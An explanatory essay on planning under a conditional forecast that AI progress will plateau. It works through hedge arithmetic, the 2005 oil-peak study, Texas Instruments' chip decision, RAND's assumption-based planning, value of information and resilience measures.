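A hedge is something planners pay for now to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose a hedge costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if the plateau fails to come. It pays on average when

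100 × P(no plateau) > 10

so the chance of no plateau has to be above 10%. In the worked example, where the chance of a plateau is 0.52, the hedge saves 48 on average. If it prevented only a quarter of the loss, the threshold would rise to 40%, and it would still be worth buying.

Greater confidence in the conditional forecast doesn't change the decision. Suppose engineers become certain that growth will stop without a breakthrough. If a breakthrough has a 40% chance, and growth has a 90% chance of continuing after one, the chance that growth will continue is still 36% (0.4 × 0.9). The hedge is worthwhile unless the chance of a breakthrough falls below about 11%.

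Planners who overlook the no-breakthrough condition can turn down a hedge worth buying. Suppose the hedge costs 30. A planner who reads the 80% conditional forecast as unconditional expects the hedge to save only 100 × 0.2 = 20, and turns it down. The hedge would save 48 on average, so refusing it loses an average of 18.

### Preparing for an oil peak

In the oil debate, an unexpected peak would have been damaging, so the hedge was to prepare for one. In *Peaking of World Oil Production*, a study for the US Department of Energy, Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling (2005) compared crash programmes begun at the peak, ten years before it and twenty years before it. They urged governments to start well before the peak.

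The programmes used five methods that were already commercial or nearly so: more efficient vehicles, better recovery from old fields, heavy oil and oil sands, and liquid fuels made from coal and from natural gas. Together these would save or supply 15 to 20 million barrels a day after ten years. Hirsch and colleagues assumed that production would peak at 100 million barrels a day and then fall by 2% a year, while demand kept growing at the same rate. Ten years after the peak, demand would be about 122 million barrels a day and production about 82 million. A programme begun at the peak would fill at most half the gap. Starting ten years before the peak would postpone the shortage by about a decade, and starting twenty years before it would prevent a shortage for at least two decades after the peak.

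The work would be slow because of its scale. Americans would take 10 to 15 years to replace half of their cars at the normal rate, and a single large coal-to-liquids plant could easily take more than a decade to build. The calculation optimistically assumed that governments would approve everything immediately.

Hirsch and colleagues called the risks asymmetric: starting too early would waste money, while starting too late could cost the American economy trillions of dollars. But asymmetry alone doesn't justify a hedge. Spending 10 to prevent a loss of 100 is a bad purchase if the loss has only a 5% chance of happening. Hirsch and colleagues gave no probability for any date, although they listed twelve forecasts, ranging from a peak in 2006 to no visible peak. They also acknowledged that most earlier predictions of a peak had been wrong.

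Their forecast also assumed no breakthrough. They excluded undefined new technologies as "purely speculative" and listed a scientific breakthrough as a wild card. They discussed horizontal drilling, which had become economic by the 1990s without reversing the decline in the lower 48 states. The shale boom began four years after the forecast, but the team's follow-up book treated the decline in world production as more imminent than before, according to Resilience's *Review of "The Impending World Energy Mess"*.

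World crude output was still growing in 2018, so a crash programme in 2005 would have been premature. Hirsch and colleagues considered only substitute fuels that would cost less than $50 a barrel to make. If oil sold for $10 a barrel less than the substitutes cost, making 15 million barrels a day would lose about $55 billion a year. Something similar had already happened on a smaller scale in the United States, where the synthetic fuel projects of the 1970s might have looked prescient, the team wrote, if oil prices had not collapsed in the mid-1980s.

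Early action would also have had a benefit unrelated to a peak. If the plants had survived the years of low prices, substitutes on the scale that Hirsch and colleagues proposed could have replaced all the oil that war shut in across the Middle East in May 2026. This makes the programme look better than a response to a simple false alarm, but it probably does not justify a crash effort in 2005.

### Betting against smaller chips

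The opposite mistake is to plan for a plateau and miss the growth that follows. Dennard said that betting against Moore's law was often a losing game and that Texas Instruments had quit far too early.

He did not say which decision he meant, but the most likely one was made in 2007. According to Design & Reuse's *TI talks about IC production strategy* (2007), TI decided to finish its own 45-nanometre process for digital logic and then stop the expensive work of developing new ones. It would rely on foundries, factories that make chips for other companies. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors for more than a decade afterwards.

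Texas Instruments is a weak example of a lost bet, however, because it could still buy chips with smaller transistors from foundries. Foundries already made nearly half of its logic chips, and analysts thought the share could reach 70%, as Design & Reuse's *TI takes two approaches to IC manufacturing* (2007) reports. The company was meanwhile expanding its own production of analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound or temperature. In Texas Instruments' *Why 45- to 130-nanometer process nodes matter*, a company executive explains that larger transistors suit many industrial and automotive products because they tolerate higher voltages.

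The company gave up the chance to make the most advanced chips itself and avoided the rising cost of developing them. It quit too early if that chance was worth more than the savings. A chipmaker that had cancelled every product needing smaller transistors would have been far more exposed to the forecast being wrong.

### Planning around assumptions

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a planning method for the US Army that suits forecasts with conditions. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

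1. List the assumptions that the plan rests on, and keep those whose failure would force a major change.
2. Work out what could plausibly make each of them fail within the period of the plan.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less safe.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true, or help to overturn it if the planners would prefer that.
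5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the last two steps with a dinner date. If your car is unreliable, you could take it to a garage beforehand, which is a shaping action, or ask a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs, which is a hedging action.

Dewar and colleagues also describe how the oil company Shell planned an expensive platform for the Troll gas field. Shell assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet gas. Its planners realised that a reforming Soviet leadership might end the limit, and identified Mikhail Gorbachev as someone to watch. Shell hedged by cutting the platform's cost and refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. After oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.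 This is one success, chosen by people who favour the approach. Dewar and colleagues accept that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works.

Planners can delay an action if a signpost will give enough warning for it to take effect, or if they could act quickly enough after the assumption had failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now. In 2005 there was reason to consider acting early on oil substitutes, because they would take more than a decade and volatile prices could have hidden the approach of a peak. But a government could have started with the slowest parts, such as obtaining permits and building one full-size plant, for a small fraction of the cost of a crash programme.

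The table applies the method to two imaginary governments. One expects AI to level off by 2030, as in the OECD's stall scenario, and the other expects no plateau. The thresholds are illustrative.

| | Plan that assumes a plateau by 2030 | Plan that assumes no plateau |
|---|---|---|
| What the government does | Writes safety rules and signs ten-year contracts to fit today's models | Stops training junior officials and builds power stations for data centres |
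| Main assumption | Electricity runs short, and better algorithms don't make up for it | Computing and algorithms keep improving quickly |
| What could break it | A much more efficient training method | A shortage of electricity or investment |
| Signpost | The computing needed to reach a fixed score falls more than tenfold in a year | Training computing grows by less than 50% a year for two years, with no faster gains from algorithms |
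| Shaping action | Negotiate international limits on training | Speed up connections to the electricity grid |
| Hedging action | Add break clauses to contracts, and train inspectors to test stronger models | Keep training some officials, and build power stations where other customers can use them |

Some hedges have to start before their signposts appear. If inspectors take three years to train and a new method reaches products within months, the government that expects a plateau has to start training inspectors now. It may also need to require companies to report large gains in efficiency, since they could otherwise keep that signpost secret. The other government has to train officials in 2025 if it wants to recruit people with five years' experience in 2030.

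Dewar and colleagues recommend examining failed assumptions one at a time, because ten assumptions can fail in 1,023 different combinations. But people planning for AI should examine failures with a common cause together. A financial crisis, for example, could cut spending on power stations and research at the same time.

### Which questions are worth asking

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. The hedge in the earlier example costs 10. A government that knew whether the plateau would come would buy the hedge only when needed, at an average cost of 0.48 × 10 = 4.8. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 10 − 4.8 = 5.2.

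Knowing whether a breakthrough will come would not change this decision. The chance of no plateau is 90% with a breakthrough and 20% without one, so the government would buy the hedge in both cases. If the hedge cost 30, this knowledge would be useful. The government would buy the hedge if it knew a breakthrough was coming, and would otherwise accept an expected loss of 20. Its average cost would be 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24, which is 6 less than always buying the hedge.

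In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions about a different subject, the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute team interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for settling them.

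Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it happened or did not. The researchers used these answers to calculate how much each question could be expected to change a forecaster's beliefs. An event that would greatly change those beliefs but almost certainly won't happen scores low. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The difference was statistically significant for those questions but not for later ones.

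The popular questions were easy to beat, because nobody had chosen them for what they would reveal about extinction. The scores also depend on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds, which researchers can't check until the questions start to be settled in 2030. The choice of people matters too, because the superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the specialists also valued questions about whether developers had made AI systems behave as intended.

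McCaslin and colleagues measured changes in belief, which may not change a decision. News of a breakthrough, for example, would not change the decision about the hedge that costs 10. A government should therefore start with its decisions and look for questions whose answers would change them. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint approach from RAND and Metaculus, is one way to narrow the list of questions. It combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts and focuses on influences that are important and uncertain.

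### Seeing that no breakthrough came, or preventing one

A government that wants to slow AI research might misuse a plateau forecast. If the forecast gives growth an 80% chance of stopping without a breakthrough, the government might wrongly conclude that preventing breakthroughs would give an 80% chance of a plateau. The 80% applies if we observe that no breakthrough has come, and the chance could be different if the government prevented one.

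Suppose nobody knows whether progress in AI is about to become hard or stay easy, and both are equally likely.

| | Progress is hard | Progress is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no breakthrough | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a plateau without one | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The overall chance of no breakthrough is 0.6, and the chance of a plateau without one is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 0.8

In the worked example, the chance that progress is hard starts at 50%. If researchers are free to look for a breakthrough and find none, that is evidence that progress is hard, and the chance rises to 75%. If a ban stops them from looking, the lack of a breakthrough isn't evidence about how hard progress is, so the chance stays at 50%. The chance of a plateau under a fully effective ban is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

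A rule that slows research would probably slow ordinary improvements as well as breakthroughs, which would raise the chance of a plateau above 0.7. It might also push research abroad, which would lower that chance. The conditional forecast includes neither effect. Officials should ask forecasters about the policy itself, for example: "What is the chance of a plateau if the government adopts this rule in January, for reasons unrelated to recent AI news?"

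The last part of that question matters because the reasons for a policy can be evidence. One platform question in McCaslin and colleagues' comparison concerned restrictions on computing. Such restrictions could reduce the danger from AI, but a forecaster who saw a government impose them might still become more worried, reasoning that governments seldom act until something alarming has happened.

### Measures that help either way

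Some measures are worth taking whether or not AI levels off. Better computer security in hospitals, for instance, protects them from criminals using today's models as well as stronger ones. If the security costs 10 and prevents a loss of 20 with a plateau and 60 without one, it is worth buying however likely a plateau is.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that resilience of this kind is the most neglected defence against AI risks and should become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so society can't rely only on making models behave well or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They also think organisations change more slowly than AI, which is a reason to start early. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to controls on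 what AI systems can do.

Resilience costs money, and much of its benefit is in the disasters it prevents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favors it over restrictions on what companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

Critics can reply that some choices cannot be hedged. A developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, and a government has to either allow that release or forbid it. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention. If that is right, failing to take such measures could do more damage than taking them.

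For such a choice, the government has to compare the two losses directly. Suppose forbidding a release leaves society worse off by 40 if AI levels off and better off by 160 if it doesn't. If p is the chance of no plateau, forbidding the release is better when 160p > 40(1 − p), or when p is above 20%. For someone who puts the benefit at 40 instead of 160, the threshold is 50%. At the worked example's 48%, someone using the first estimate would forbid the release and someone using the second would allow it, even though both accept the same forecast.

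A government can sometimes make the choice less final by delaying the release. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. A delay is easier to defend if it has an end date and a signpost is likely to resolve some of the uncertainty before then.
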